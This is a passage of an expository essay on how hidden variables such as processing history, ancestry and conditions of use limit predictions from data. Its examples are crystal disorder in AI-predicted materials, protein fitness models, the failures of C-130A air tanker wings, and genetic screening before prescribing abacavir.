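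That exception does not cover quenched steel. Martensite forms when steel cools too fast to reach its most stable state, so the steel's structure depends on its processing history as well as its composition. Tian and colleagues also expect structural information to matter for materials made far from equilibrium.

### Atoms that share positions

Even a full list of atomic positions can omit whether a crystal is *disordered*, meaning that two or more elements share a set of positions at random. Most computed crystal records assign one element to each position. The ordered and disordered versions can have the same composition and nearly the same overall arrangement, and may differ only by a few weak peaks in X-ray diffraction, the usual way to identify a crystal.

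Disorder was central to a dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes compounds predicted by computer. As first published, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the materials was new. They judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds that had been predicted as new ordered ones. They also found the automated analysis of the X-ray data unreliable.

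Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied that the project had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, and accepted that a human could analyse the samples better. That answers part of the criticism, since better analysis would have caught more of the disorder after synthesis, but the list of targets would still have included a known disordered compound as a new ordered one.

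A similar question arose over MatterGen, Microsoft's generative model for crystals. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used it to propose materials with a target stiffness and synthesized one of them, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆. Its measured stiffness was within 20% of the target. The model had placed tantalum and chromium at separate positions in the crystal, but the paper acknowledges that they were mixed in the sample. In *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) argued that the product was a disordered compound known since 1972 and that MatterGen's training data had included it.

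Zeni and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. Their novelty check treats two ordered records as the same material if both could be versions of one disordered crystal. This reduces double counting, but it doesn't predict whether a proposed crystal will be disordered when someone makes it. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained models on experimentally determined crystals to predict this.

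Such a model can succeed where the elements themselves favour order or disorder, but it has less relevant information where the outcome depends on processing. For example, an alloy of three parts copper to one part gold becomes ordered if it cools slowly through about 390 °C, but stays disordered if quenched from above that temperature.

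## Protein sequences: selection mixed with ancestry

A protein's amino acid sequence reveals more about the protein than a steel's composition does about the steel, because the sequence largely determines how the chain folds. Public databases also hold an enormous number of natural sequences, each from an organism whose ancestors all lived long enough to reproduce. A sequence can be common in these databases because it works well or because the organisms that carry it are closely related, so a model that learns which sequences are common does not necessarily learn which ones work well.

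### Why probability stands in for fitness

*Fitness* here means how well an organism with a given sequence survives and reproduces. Laboratories usually measure something narrower, such as the protein's stability or the growth of cells that depend on it. These experiments cover only small regions around known proteins, so researchers also estimate fitness from natural sequences alone. They train a generative model, either on one family of related proteins or on proteins of every kind, and compare the probabilities q that it gives to a mutated sequence and to the natural one:

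score = log q(mutant) − log q(natural)

A strongly negative score predicts that the mutation is harmful. Bisardi, Di Bari and colleagues (2026) explain why in their review of the field, *Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models*. Natural sequences have survived selection, so they must be among the fitter ones. The review adds that such samples are "informative, albeit evolutionarily biased".

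Population genetics supplies a more exact argument. Imagine following a single lineage for an extremely long time. Mutations arise at random, and fitter ones are more likely to spread. Under fairly general conditions, the share of time that the lineage spends at each sequence x settles down to

p∞(x) = exp(βf(x)) / Z

where f(x) is the logarithm of fitness, β is a positive constant that depends on population size, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the *stationary distribution*, and it no longer depends on where the lineage started. Taking logarithms gives

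f(x) = (log p∞(x) + log Z) / β

If a lineage spends ten times as long at one sequence as at another, the log fitnesses of the two sequences differ by log 10 / β, or about 2.3/β. Anyone who knew p∞ could therefore rank every sequence by fitness. But a database samples p₀, the distribution of sequences that exist today.

### Evolution along a tree

Humans and chimpanzees have haemoglobin chains with identical amino acid sequences, mainly because the two species had a common ancestor several million years ago. The match does not show that every other sequence would carry oxygen less well. Databases also distort the picture because biologists have sequenced some organisms far more than others. Valence Labs' *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* summarizes a study in which, after accounting for the type of protein, species explained 26% to 69% of the variation in the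 probabilities that protein models assign.

In *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness*, Weinstein, Amin and colleagues (2022) studied how ancestry affects estimates of fitness. Their model is a family tree whose root is a sequence drawn from p∞. Along each branch, a copy of the sequence at the start evolves under mutation and selection for the length of the branch. The dataset contains only the present-day sequences at the tips of the tree.

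The tips of a tree are independent draws from p∞ if the last branches are infinitely long, and copies of a single draw if every branch has zero length. Real trees lie between these extremes. Standard fitness models assume that the tips are independent, while standard software for reconstructing family trees assumes branches of finite length and no differences in fitness. Biologists often apply both to the same sequences.

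The simplest example replaces the sequence with a single number. Fitness peaks at μ and falls with the squared distance from it. A lineage that starts at x₀ moves at random but also tends to return toward the peak, so after a time τ its value has the distribution

Normal(μ + (x₀ − μ)e^(−τ/2), σ²(1 − e^(−τ)))

where the two entries are the mean and the variance. After a very long time this becomes Normal(μ, σ²), which is p∞. Two present-day species have a covariance of σ²e^(−t/2), where t is the total length of the branches connecting them, so close relatives have nearly the same value.

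Suppose that the peak is at 0 and σ is 1. Half a unit of time ago, an ancestor with the value 1.5 split into a vast number of species. They have moved only part of the way back to the peak:

- their average is 1.5 × e^(−0.25) ≈ 1.17;
- their variance is 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39.

An analyst who treats these species as draws from p∞ will conclude that the best value is 1.17 and that selection is stricter than it is. Adding more species makes the analyst more certain of 1.17 but does not correct the error.

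The same distribution of values would arise if the peak were really at 1.17, the stationary variance were 0.39, and the species had separated so long ago that they were independent. In simulations with randomly branching trees, Weinstein and colleagues likewise found that the observed distribution did not approach p∞ as the number of species grew, and that a new random tree gave a very different distribution.

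### Why unlimited sequences do not settle the matter

Correlations between species don't distinguish these worlds, even though the species share a recent ancestor in only one of them. The proof assumes *exchangeability*, which means that a dataset has the same probability whatever the order of its sequences. This is reasonable when the sequences all come from the present and their order carries no information, but less reasonable for viruses with known collection dates spread over many years.

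The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable series is equivalent to drawing a distribution G at random once and then drawing every item independently from G. In the example, the ancestor's value fixes G, and the species are then independent draws from Normal(1.17, 0.39). The analyst has only one run of evolution, and therefore only one G, but would need several runs with different ancestors to see that species in the same run are correlated.

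The last step is to construct a rival fitness function. Let p_G(x) be the probability of x under G, and define

f̃(x) = log p_G(x) / β

Putting f̃ into the formula for the stationary distribution gives exp(βf̃(x)) = p_G(x). A world with log fitness f̃ and infinitely long branches would therefore produce exactly the observed distribution, whatever the true fitness function and tree were. When f̃ differs from f, we can't tell which is right from the sequences alone, however many we have.

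The theorem does not show how different f̃ and f are. If the branches are long enough, the two are almost the same and the standard method works. This may be why the method does well on some rapidly mutating viruses. Bisardi and colleagues report that models trained on virus sequences from patients correctly ranked mutant strains by how well the strains replicate, although they say that, in general, ranking by score rarely gives the same order as ranking by fitness.

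Knowing the true family tree would help only partly. In the example, someone who knew when the species split, and that fitness has a single peak of the assumed shape, could correct the variance from 0.39 to 1. Their estimate of the peak's location would still depend on one ancestor, whose value might be far from the peak. The average of the descendants varies around the true peak with a standard deviation of e^(−0.25), or 0.78, so an approximate 95% interval for the peak runs from −0.4 to 2.7. Even infinitely many of these relatives would locate the peak only as precisely as about 1.65 unrelated species. Weinstein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for general trees, where data may narrow down the fitness function without determining it, even if the tree and the function's form are known.

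### Ancestry as an unknown proposal distribution

This theorem does not prove the claim about unrecorded variables, because fitness in the tree model depends only on the sequence, which the dataset records in full. No unrecorded property is comparable to a bad weld or a tempering temperature. The dataset does omit a list of the sequences that arose during evolution. Ancestry corresponds to the unknown proposal distribution, since a sequence may be common because it works well or because a successful ancestor happened to have it.

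The theorem therefore concerns data that contain only survivors. If a laboratory measures the fitness of both good and bad variants, a model can learn the difference directly. A model could not learn about flaws and loads this way from the workshop's pass and fail labels.

Experiments that speed up evolution show the effect of the proposal distribution directly. *Modeling Protein Evolution via Generative Inference* (Di Bari, Mora and colleagues, 2026) examines an experiment that took bacteria carrying TEM1, an enzyme that protects them from antibiotics, through 12 rounds of mutation and selection. DNA specifies each amino acid with three letters, and changing one letter can produce only some of the other amino acids. Variants that needed about one letter change appeared more often than variants that needed more, even when the rarer variants were equally fit or fitter. A model trained on those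 frequencies would partly reflect how easily each mutation arose.

Di Bari and colleagues also fitted a generative model to natural relatives of the proteins in four such experiments and used it to simulate evolution. Simulating each sequence separately failed to reproduce the family relationships in the experiments, but simulating a whole population, with mutation, selection and a limited number of survivors in each round, reproduced them. Over long times, the population simulation no longer sampled the distribution that the generative model had learned, so a sequence's frequency again did not directly reflect its estimated fitness.

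Real proteins also have unrecorded variables. The best sequence for an enzyme can depend on the surrounding temperature and on the other proteins in the cell, and both differ between species. The tree model uses one fitness function for every branch, so the theorem does not address these differences.

### How a worse fit can give better predictions

Fitness models succeed in practice even though p₀ can differ so much from p∞. One explanation may be that real branches are long enough for p₀ and p∞ to be nearly equal. Weinstein and colleagues proposed another, that the models succeed partly because they cannot fit p₀ exactly.

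Suppose two mutations occur at different positions and neither affects fitness. The first arises in one lineage, and the second later arises in a descendant that already has the first, so no organism has the second mutation alone. If the three existing types are equally common, the first mutation occurs in two thirds of the data and the second in one third. A model fitted to these data that treats the two positions as independent gives the missing type a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%.

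| Sequence | Share of the data (p₀) | Independent-sites model | Stationary distribution (p∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mutation | 33% | 22% | 25% |
| First mutation only | 33% | 44% | 25% |
| Both mutations | 33% | 22% | 25% |
| Second mutation only | 0% | 11% | 25% |

A model that fit the data perfectly would give the missing type a probability of zero. The simpler model fits the data less well but is closer to the true stationary distribution. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, is 0.11, compared with 0.29 for the data.

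The improvement comes from assuming that the positions are independent. The same data could arise if the second mutation were lethal without the first. The simple model would then wrongly predict that the missing type was viable, and no one could detect the mistake from the sequences.

Weinstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The member of a model family that fits the data best is closer to p∞ than the data are, provided that the family can represent p∞ closely enough relative to how badly it fits p₀. If the family can represent p₀ exactly, the advantage disappears because the best-fitting model is p₀ itself. The proof also requires the family to have a mathematical property that simple sequence models have but neural networks may lack.

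Testing this on real proteins required comparing fitness models with p₀, which is unknown. The researchers estimated it with BEAR, a statistical model that can approach essentially any distribution as its data grow. BEAR also gives a range of plausible versions of p₀, and a fitness model counted as better than p₀ if it predicted better than at least 97.5% of them. The tests used 37 laboratory assays of mutated proteins and 97 human genes for which doctors had classified some mutations as harmful or harmless. The three fitness models were one that treats positions independently and two neural networks, EVE and Wavenet.

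| Model | Assays won by the model | Assays won by p₀ | Genes won by the model | Genes won by p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent positions | 35 of 37 | 0 | 31 of 97 | 5 |
| EVE | 35 of 37 | 1 | 46 of 97 | 4 |
| Wavenet | 36 of 37 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The assays are strong evidence that fitting p₀ perfectly would give worse predictions. The evidence from genes is weaker, since 61 comparisons for the simplest model and 47 for EVE had no clear winner, probably because most genes had only a few classified mutations.

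Weinstein and colleagues also gradually relaxed the assumptions of a neural network. As its fit to natural sequences improved, its predictions of laboratory results tended to get worse. The original network's predictions were better than p₀'s on 28 of the 37 assays and worse on six.

These results depend on BEAR's estimate of p₀. In simulations with little data, the test favoured the fitness model too often. On the real data, BEAR predicted held-out natural sequences better than Wavenet for 27 of the 37 assays and about equally well for the rest, which suggests that it had enough data. The same check was impossible for the other two models because they work only on aligned sequences. The test also does not show that ancestry causes the difference between p₀ and fitness, since uneven sampling of species could have a similar effect.

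### Whether larger models predict better

The 2022 paper warned that larger models trained on more sequences would not necessarily estimate fitness better. Researchers now usually test this on ProteinGym, which *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes as a benchmark of 217 laboratory assays covering millions of mutated sequences. The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a model ranks the sequences perfectly and about 0 when its ranking is no better than chance.

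Later evidence supports the warning for models that use raw probabilities. In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that in three prominent model families, models with a medium number of adjustable parameters outperform those with the most.

| Model family | Sizes with better predictions | Sizes with worse predictions |
|---|---|---|
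| ESM2 | 650 million and 3 billion | 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

*protein lms* (2026), a researcher's survey of the field, describes a similar pattern in a model that also uses protein structure. As the model grew, its fit to natural sequences kept improving, but its performance on other tasks peaked at about 110 million parameters.

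Hou and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' confidence. Larger models tend to give higher probabilities to natural sequences. If a model gives the natural amino acid a probability close to 1 at every position, it will predict that almost every mutation is harmful. A very small model gives most amino acids similar probabilities, so it predicts that most mutations have little effect. On 154 assays from ProteinGym, predictions were best when the model gave the natural amino acids an average probability of about 0.3.

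PTEN, a human protein that helps prevent cancer, shows both problems. About 20% of its mutations are harmful in laboratory tests. Predictions from the ESM2 model with 150 million parameters had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the effects of mutations on cell growth and 0.46 with their effects on stability. For the smallest model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 15 billion, both correlations were below 0.3.

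This explanation overlaps only partly with ancestry. Proteins with more relatives in the training data tend to get higher probabilities, but Hou and colleagues found that an excess of relatives did not cause the drop in performance at high probabilities. Chance in training also affects the probabilities. Among five copies of one model, trained on the same data from different random starting points, one gave the amino acids of a protein called Mafg an average probability of about 33%, and another gave them about 10%. Models trained on a single protein family did not show the same drop in performance at high probabilities.

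*From Likelihood to Fitness*, by Pugh, Nuñez-Valencia and colleagues (2025), is the main evidence that large models can do better. Jonathan Frazer, one of the four people who wrote the 2022 paper, also worked on this one. The method averages a model's scores across many sequences under similar selection. Accidents in the history of one lineage tend to cancel out, while effects common to all the sequences remain. The method works with existing models without retraining. On laboratory and clinical benchmarks, it improved predictions for models of different types and sizes, and it made the largest protein models the most accurate.

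The large models had evidently learned more about fitness than their raw probabilities reflected. This does not contradict the theorem, because the method adds the assumption that the averaged sequences face similar selection. Pugh and colleagues justify the averaging with the model of evolution used in the one-dimensional example, but they report that averaging seems to help more broadly.

In *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins*, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) trained the ProGen3 models, the largest of which has 46 billion parameters. Larger models improved more when researchers adjusted them with laboratory data, and they also generated working proteins from a wider range of families. So the largest model can do worse than a smaller one on raw probabilities and still be the better starting point when measurements are available.

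More natural sequences may also help. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compared 14 models trained on yearly versions of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Predictions improved overall, though not every year, and showed no sign of levelling off. This is consistent with the theorem, because a finite model can still be far from the best estimate that sequences permit.

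Other teams have made progress without much larger models. *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) presents PoET-2, a model with only 182 million parameters that can also use related sequences and protein structures. The structures mainly improved predictions of stability and helped little in predicting which mutations cause disease. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) disputes the view that models using only sequences are inherently limited, and reports highly accurate predictions from ESM models trained to learn from one another. In the *ProtLingo* (2026) comparison, larger standard models generally scored highest. These results make it hard to defend a single best size for protein models, but they don't show that a model that fits natural sequences better also estimates fitness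 better.

### Properties that natural selection never tested

Even a perfect estimate of p∞ would cover only the properties that affected survival in nature, and drug developers often need others. Human blood contains roughly 10 milligrams of antibodies per millilitre, but these are of many different kinds, so any one antibody is usually far more dilute. A drug injected under the skin may need 100 milligrams or more of a single antibody per millilitre, because the dose has to fit into a small volume. At such concentrations the molecules can stick to one another and make the liquid too thick to inject easily. The drug also has to survive months of storage.

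Developers call the properties that make an antibody practical as a drug its *developability*. Ginkgo's *PROPHET-Ab for antibody developability* includes low viscosity, a long life in the body and low polyreactivity (little tendency to stick to unrelated molecules). Natural antibodies have been partly selected for some of these properties. The immune system removes many cells whose antibodies attack the body's own molecules, and antibodies have to remain folded at body temperature. But they have not been selected for staying fluid in a concentrated solution, just as the bicycle designs had not been tested for strength.

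In 2025 the company Ginkgo Datapoints ran a blinded competition to predict developability. It drew 113 teams from 25 countries, according to Apheris' *Antibody Developability Consortium*. The table gives the best rank correlation any team achieved for each property on the hidden test set.

| Property | Meaning | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | How strongly the antibody's surface repels water | 0.708 |
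| Thermostability | How well it withstands heat | 0.392 |
| Polyreactivity | How readily it sticks to unrelated molecules | 0.356 |
| Self-association | How readily it sticks to copies of itself | 0.337 |
| Titer | How much of it cells produce | 0.310 |

If predictions and measurements follow a joint bell curve, a model with a rank correlation of 0.31 puts two random antibodies in the right order about 60% of the time, and one with 0.708 does so about 76% of the time. Chance would give 50%. No method was best in every category. The result for self-association, which matters especially for concentrated drugs, is among the weakest.

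The sequence may still contain the necessary information despite the low scores. Teams generally scored better on the public training data, even on parts held out for testing, than on the hidden antibodies, which suggests that the models overfitted by learning peculiarities of a small dataset. Ginkgo blames the slow progress of developability models largely on a shortage of training data, and Apheris is organizing measurements of 10,000 antibodies under a single set of protocols. Both companies have a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but it can be tested. If repeated measurements of the same antibody agree closely, its sequence largely determines the result under that protocol, and better models or more data could raise the scores.

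A single protocol also fixes the concentration, acidity and salt content of the solution, which drug developers can change. An antibody that makes one solution too thick to inject may be usable in another, or at half the concentration and twice the volume. A dataset that combined successful antibodies from many companies but recorded only their sequences would omit these choices, so the same sequence could appear as both a success and a failure.

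## Conditions of use: transport aircraft turned into air tankers

An operator can give an aircraft a new job without changing its design, much as a drug developer can put the same antibody into a different solution. For about half a century, American companies bought retired military aircraft, fitted them with tanks and used them to drop retardant, a mixture that slows burning, on forest fires. These air tankers included the Lockheed C-130A, a four-engine transport. Long service with the Air Force had tested its design under the real conditions of military transport, but not those of firefighting.

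### The wings that failed near Walker

On 17 June 2002, a C-130A was making its sixth drop of the day near Walker, California, when its wings folded upward and broke off. All three crew members died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Accident Final Report* (2022) reconstructs the accident from a witness's video. The aircraft had flown down a steep valley and was pulling out of its descent as the retardant left the tank. The right wing failed first, and the left less than a second later.

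Investigators found a 12-inch fatigue crack in the lower skin of the right wing, near the joint with the fuselage. Cracks had started at two rivet holes and grown until they met. Lockheed had installed a reinforcing plate, called a doubler, over that part of the skin, and it would have hidden the crack from anyone looking at the wing from outside. The metal met its specification.

The Air Force received the aircraft new in 1957 and flew it for 19,547 hours. Civilian operators then flew it for another 2,316 hours. The last of them, Hawkins & Powers, inspected it according to Air Force manuals written for its original military missions. Nobody had worked out whether those inspections suited an older aircraft that now fought fires at low level.

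The company's programme required detailed wing inspections at least every 2,400 flight hours, and the last full one was 1,446 hours before the accident. Lockheed later concluded that a firefighting C-130 might need inspections up to 12 times as often as one in typical military transport, which on this schedule would mean as often as every 200 hours. But neither the company's programme nor the Air Force's inspection manual specifically required a check of the rivet holes under that doubler, so more frequent inspections of the same kind might still have missed the crack.

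In 1993 the Air Force urged the FAA to require civilian operators to follow the full Air Force maintenance plan, including the heavy overhauls that the tankers' programmes left out. The US Forest Service, which hired the tankers, and the companies that flew them objected because of the cost. The FAA had still not imposed the requirement when the wings failed in 2002.

### How a retardant drop loads a wing

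In level flight, an aircraft's wings lift its weight, a load of 1 g. Pulling out of a dive at 2 g doubles the lift and bends the wings further upward. A tanker on a mountain fire descends steeply, levels off a few hundred feet above the ground, drops its load and climbs away, often through rough air caused by the fire and the ridges. It may do this several times a day.

Dropping the retardant also raises the load factor. Suppose a tanker weighing 85,000 pounds drops 27,000 pounds at once. Its wings are still lifting 85,000 pounds, but the aircraft now weighs only 58,000, so the load factor rises from 1 g to 85/58, or about 1.5 g, even without any extra lift.

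The measured increase can be much larger. In *Flight Loads and Airframe Usage Analysis of Next-Generation Airtankers*, Rokhsaz, Kliment and Rollins (2026) studied recordings from 16 converted airliners of two closely related types, the BAe-146 and the RJ-85. In two of the four drops they show in detail, the load rose by 1.2 to 1.5 g. For the tanker in the example, a rise of 1.2 g would mean the wings were lifting about 128,000 pounds, about 50% more than before the drop. Rokhsaz and colleagues suggest that the plume of retardant changes the direction of the air flowing past the aircraft. In the other two drops, the pilots seem to have reduced the load just beforehand to compensate.

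The best early measurements come from *Operating Experiences of Retardant Bombers During Firefighting Operations* (Jewel, Morris and Avery, 1974), a NASA study of two Douglas DC-6B airliners converted into tankers. *Federal Aerial Firefighting* (Blue Ribbon Panel, 2002), a review that two federal agencies commissioned after the accidents of 2002, summarizes the results. In 415 flights and 1,175 drops, the tankers reached or exceeded their limit load, the highest load designers expect in service, while recovering from 10% of the drops. Airliners in commercial service never reached it in almost six times as many flight hours. The tankers experienced manoeuvre loads between 2.0 and 2.4 g almost 1,000 times as often as the airliners.

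A thousandfold difference in these loads does not make a wing age a thousand times as fast, because smaller loads, take-offs and landings also cause fatigue in both kinds of service. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) cites an estimate by Conair, a Canadian company that converts and flies tankers. When scheduling inspections of the Fokker F27, a small airliner, Conair counts each hour of firefighting as 5.7 hours of ordinary transport.

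In the newer recordings, which cover more than 4,000 hours of firefighting flights, the BAe-146s and RJ-85s spent less than 20 hours dropping retardant, but that phase produced the largest and most frequent manoeuvre loads. Rokhsaz and colleagues found gust loads slightly more common on ferry flights between bases than on firefighting missions, because the aircraft were faster and lighter when ferrying. A tanker's total flight hours therefore leave out most of what distinguished its work from an airliner's.

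### When only the mix of uses changes

The Air Force's experience with the C-130A was real evidence about its wing. Lockheed used the military missions of the time to calculate the life of the centre section, the part that later failed. It delivered the results in 1978:

- by 11,910 flight hours, 10% of centre sections would need major repair or replacement because of fatigue cracks;
- by 19,384 hours, half of them would.

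If passing means needing no such work, the design had a 90% chance of passing for the shorter period and a 50% chance for the longer. The NTSB said the results were valid only if the fleet's missions, yearly flying and condition stayed the same.

The way people use a design is an unrecorded variable, and the pass probability is an average over the uses:

π(x) = Σ P(use) × P(pass | x, use)

Here P(use) is the share of items that people put to a given use, and P(pass | x, use) is the share that pass in that use. The sum also works if the "uses" are the different patients who take a drug. A change in P(use) will change π(x) even if the design and the boundary stay the same.

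In an invented example, 98% of wings of design X and 96% of wings of design Y need no major repair in 10,000 hours of transport flying. In 10,000 hours of firefighting, the figures are 60% and 90%.

| Share of aircraft used for firefighting | Pass probability of X | Pass probability of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 93.0% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 90.0% |

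A model trained on the transport fleet would correctly rank X above Y, and data on more transport aircraft would make the ranking more certain. But Y becomes the better design once more than one aircraft in 16 is used to fight fires. No one could have learned this from the transport data, because they would look the same if 95% of X wings passed in firefighting.

The example gives each aircraft one use for life, but a real wing accumulates damage from every job, so "use" has to mean the wing's whole history. If firefighting aged the C-130A's centre section 5.7 times as fast as military transport, the factor for the F27, the first 10% of *new* sections would need major work after about 2,100 hours of firefighting instead of 11,910. Nobody has established that this factor applies to the C-130A, but the calculation shows how 2,316 civilian hours could matter as much as many years of military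 flying.

The design also survived military service partly because of maintenance. The aircraft had already flown longer than the 19,384 hours at which Lockheed expected half of the centre sections to need major work. As the fleet aged, the Air Force began to remove and examine every skin panel in the centre section every 42 months, and replaced those with cracks. The NTSB reports that the Air Force refurbished this aircraft about 1,500 flight hours before retiring it.

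### Whether design margins cover a new use

Designers can't foresee every use, so they make structures stronger than expected service requires. Airliners must typically withstand an ultimate load of 1.5 times the limit load. A proven transport might therefore seem to have enough reserve strength for firefighting.

One DC-6B tanker exceeded its ultimate load when the pilot pulled up to avoid a canyon wall hidden by smoke. Inspectors found no visible damage, probably because the aircraft had already made two drops and was well below its maximum weight. The Blue Ribbon Panel knew of no catastrophic structural failure in a tanker converted from a civilian airliner, although there were only a few such tankers.

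An undamaged C-130A wing would also have had an ample margin, with more than three times the strength it needed. The NTSB estimates the load at separation at 2.4 g, above the aircraft's limit of 2.0 g with the flaps extended. But the aircraft was well below its maximum weight, and Lockheed calculated that the centre section failed at only about 30% of its design strength.

The cracks had used up that margin. Lockheed estimated that the wing could still carry about half of its limit load. If the usual factor of 1.5 applied, a new wing could carry 150% of the limit load, so the cracked wing had lost about two thirds of its strength. The drawing gives the margin of a new wing, but estimating how much is left requires the wing's load history or a measurement of its cracks.

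A margin of strength can therefore cover a rare overload on a sound structure, but it covers a permanent change of use only if the structure stays strong enough between inspections. That depends on how fast cracks grow in the new use. Lockheed reported that X-rays could reliably detect cracks in the C-130A's wing once they were 0.5 to 0.75 inches long. It put the critical length, beyond which a crack can spread suddenly, at 1.72 inches in the skin. That leaves about an inch of growth in which to find a crack. Inspectors told the Blue Ribbon Panel that a crack in another type of tanker, the P-2V, grew five inches during one day of firefighting.

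A NASA study of the P-2V in the early 1970s found that the tank and the firefighting missions did no harm to the airframe, but by 2002 cracks were starting and growing rapidly throughout the P-2V fleet. Tanker operators still told the panel that firefighting was no more severe than the military missions for which their aircraft had been designed. The panel found no data to support this claim, and NASA measurements on the DC-6B suggested that firefighting was more severe.

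A sufficiently detailed drawing would have shown some sign of the danger. In 1985 Lockheed told the owners of later C-130 models to remove doublers near the same joint because they might concentrate stress. The advice did not cover the C-130A, which Lockheed no longer supported. The much later C-130J has no doublers on its lower wing skin. A model trained on detailed drawings of the whole family could learn to leave doublers out, but not how many hours of firefighting a wing that already had them could survive.

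### What inspectors and operators began to measure

A month after the Walker accident, a second Hawkins & Powers tanker, a Privateer patrol aircraft built in 1944, lost a wing in Colorado. Its retardant tanks had hidden a 21-inch fatigue crack. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA ordered wing inspections on all C-130A tankers. The Forest Service stopped hiring C-130A and Privateer tankers.

In 2004 the NTSB said that operators often lacked the design data and engineers they needed to write better maintenance programmes, and that nobody had defined the loads of firefighting or their effect on the life of each structure. The NTSB recommended basing programmes on each aircraft's original purpose, its previous flying and the measured loads of firefighting. The US government at first responded by cancelling its contracts for 33 large tankers, which had delivered a fifth of the retardant used on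 wildfires, according to *Senate Hearing 108-1032*.

Some tankers returned to service with inspections designed for firefighting. AviationPros' *Air Tanker Safety Questions Still Linger* describes a programme for the P-2V in which consultants identified 47 places on the wings and tail that needed closer examination. The first inspections found some cracks that could have become dangerous, but no widespread problem. Operators also planned to fit equipment to measure the stresses of firefighting and to adjust the inspections based on the results.

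The US Forest Service later required flight recorders on its contractors' aircraft, and Rokhsaz and colleagues analysed the data these recorders produced. The agency's *Airworthiness Assurance Guide* (2016) sets criteria for approving an aircraft for each special mission, along with a maintenance and inspection programme suited to that mission, so a good record in another job is no longer enough.

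The recorders still leave gaps. More than a quarter of the flights that Rokhsaz and colleagues examined had no reliable airspeed, and an error in storing the RJ-85s' weights prevented the team from estimating the speed of the gusts those aircraft met. Acceleration is also only an indirect measure of the stress at a particular rivet hole. The Blue Ribbon Panel had described a fuller approach, in which engineers would fit one aircraft of each type with enough sensors to record the conditions of firefighting, then calculate how quickly its structure would age. One engineering firm estimated that the analysis would cost $400,000 to $600,000 for each type, before any repairs.

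## Patient populations: the same molecule, different outcomes

A drug's conditions of use include the patient's body. Age and body size affected the risk from a Björk-Shiley valve, but a doctor can easily see both. Abacavir, an HIV drug, has the same design record for every patient, yet it is safe for most people and dangerous for some because of a gene that only a laboratory test can detect.

### How abacavir provokes an immune reaction

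Most cells display short fragments of their own proteins on their surface, each held in the groove of a molecule called HLA. Immune cells called T cells check these fragments and attack cells that display unfamiliar ones, such as pieces of a virus. HLA genes vary between people, and so does the shape of the groove. One variant, HLA-B*57:01, has a groove that abacavir fits.

The drug binds in a pocket that normally holds the last amino acid of a protein fragment. According to *Unconventional modes of peptide–HLA-I presentation change the rules of TCR engagement*, this changes the pocket's shape and chemistry, so the cell displays a different set of its own protein fragments. *The Role of Conformational Dynamics in Abacavir-Induced Hypersensitivity Syndrome* reports that the new fragments end in smaller amino acids. Some T cells respond to these fragments as foreign and attack the patient's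 own tissues.

The reaction depends on small details of the groove. It does not occur in people with a related variant that differs by only two amino acids. *The Importance of Patient-Specific Factors for Hepatic Drug Response and Toxicity* describes an experiment in which changing one amino acid stopped the T cells from recognizing the drug's effect.

Patients with this hypersensitivity reaction typically develop symptoms such as fever, rash and nausea within six weeks. They recover after stopping the drug, but restarting it can kill them, as *Human leukocyte antigen pharmacogenetics in infectious diseases* reports. *Understanding the Economic Value of Molecular Diagnostic Tests* reports that reaction rates in early clinical trials differed between racial groups, which helped to prompt the search for a gene. Two research groups independently reported the genetic link in 2002.

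### The PREDICT-1 trial

Mallal, Phillips and colleagues (2008), in *HLA-B*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir*, tested whether genetic screening could prevent the reaction. Their trial, PREDICT-1, enrolled 1,956 HIV patients in 19 countries who had never taken abacavir, and 5.6% of them carried the variant. GlaxoSmithKline paid for the trial, and its employees helped to design and analyse it.

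The researchers randomly assigned patients to two groups. In the screened group, laboratories tested each patient's blood first, and carriers did not receive abacavir. In the control group, doctors prescribed the drug as usual, and laboratories tested the blood only at the end. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was in which group.

The symptoms are easy to confuse with an infection or the side effects of other drugs. In earlier blinded trials, doctors had diagnosed the reaction in 2 to 7% of patients who were not taking abacavir. PREDICT-1 therefore added a patch test, in which doctors put abacavir on the skin some weeks after a suspected reaction and looked for a local response.

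| Result within six weeks | Screened group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor diagnosed a reaction | 27 of 803 (3.4%) | 66 of 847 (7.8%) |
| The patch test confirmed it | 0 of 802 (0%) | 23 of 842 (2.7%) |

Screening eliminated confirmed reactions. The diagnoses that remained in the screened group were probably mostly false alarms.

In the control group, 23 of the 48 gene carriers with usable results had a confirmed reaction, so the test's *positive predictive value* was 47.9%. None of the 794 non-carriers had one, so its *negative predictive value* was 100%.

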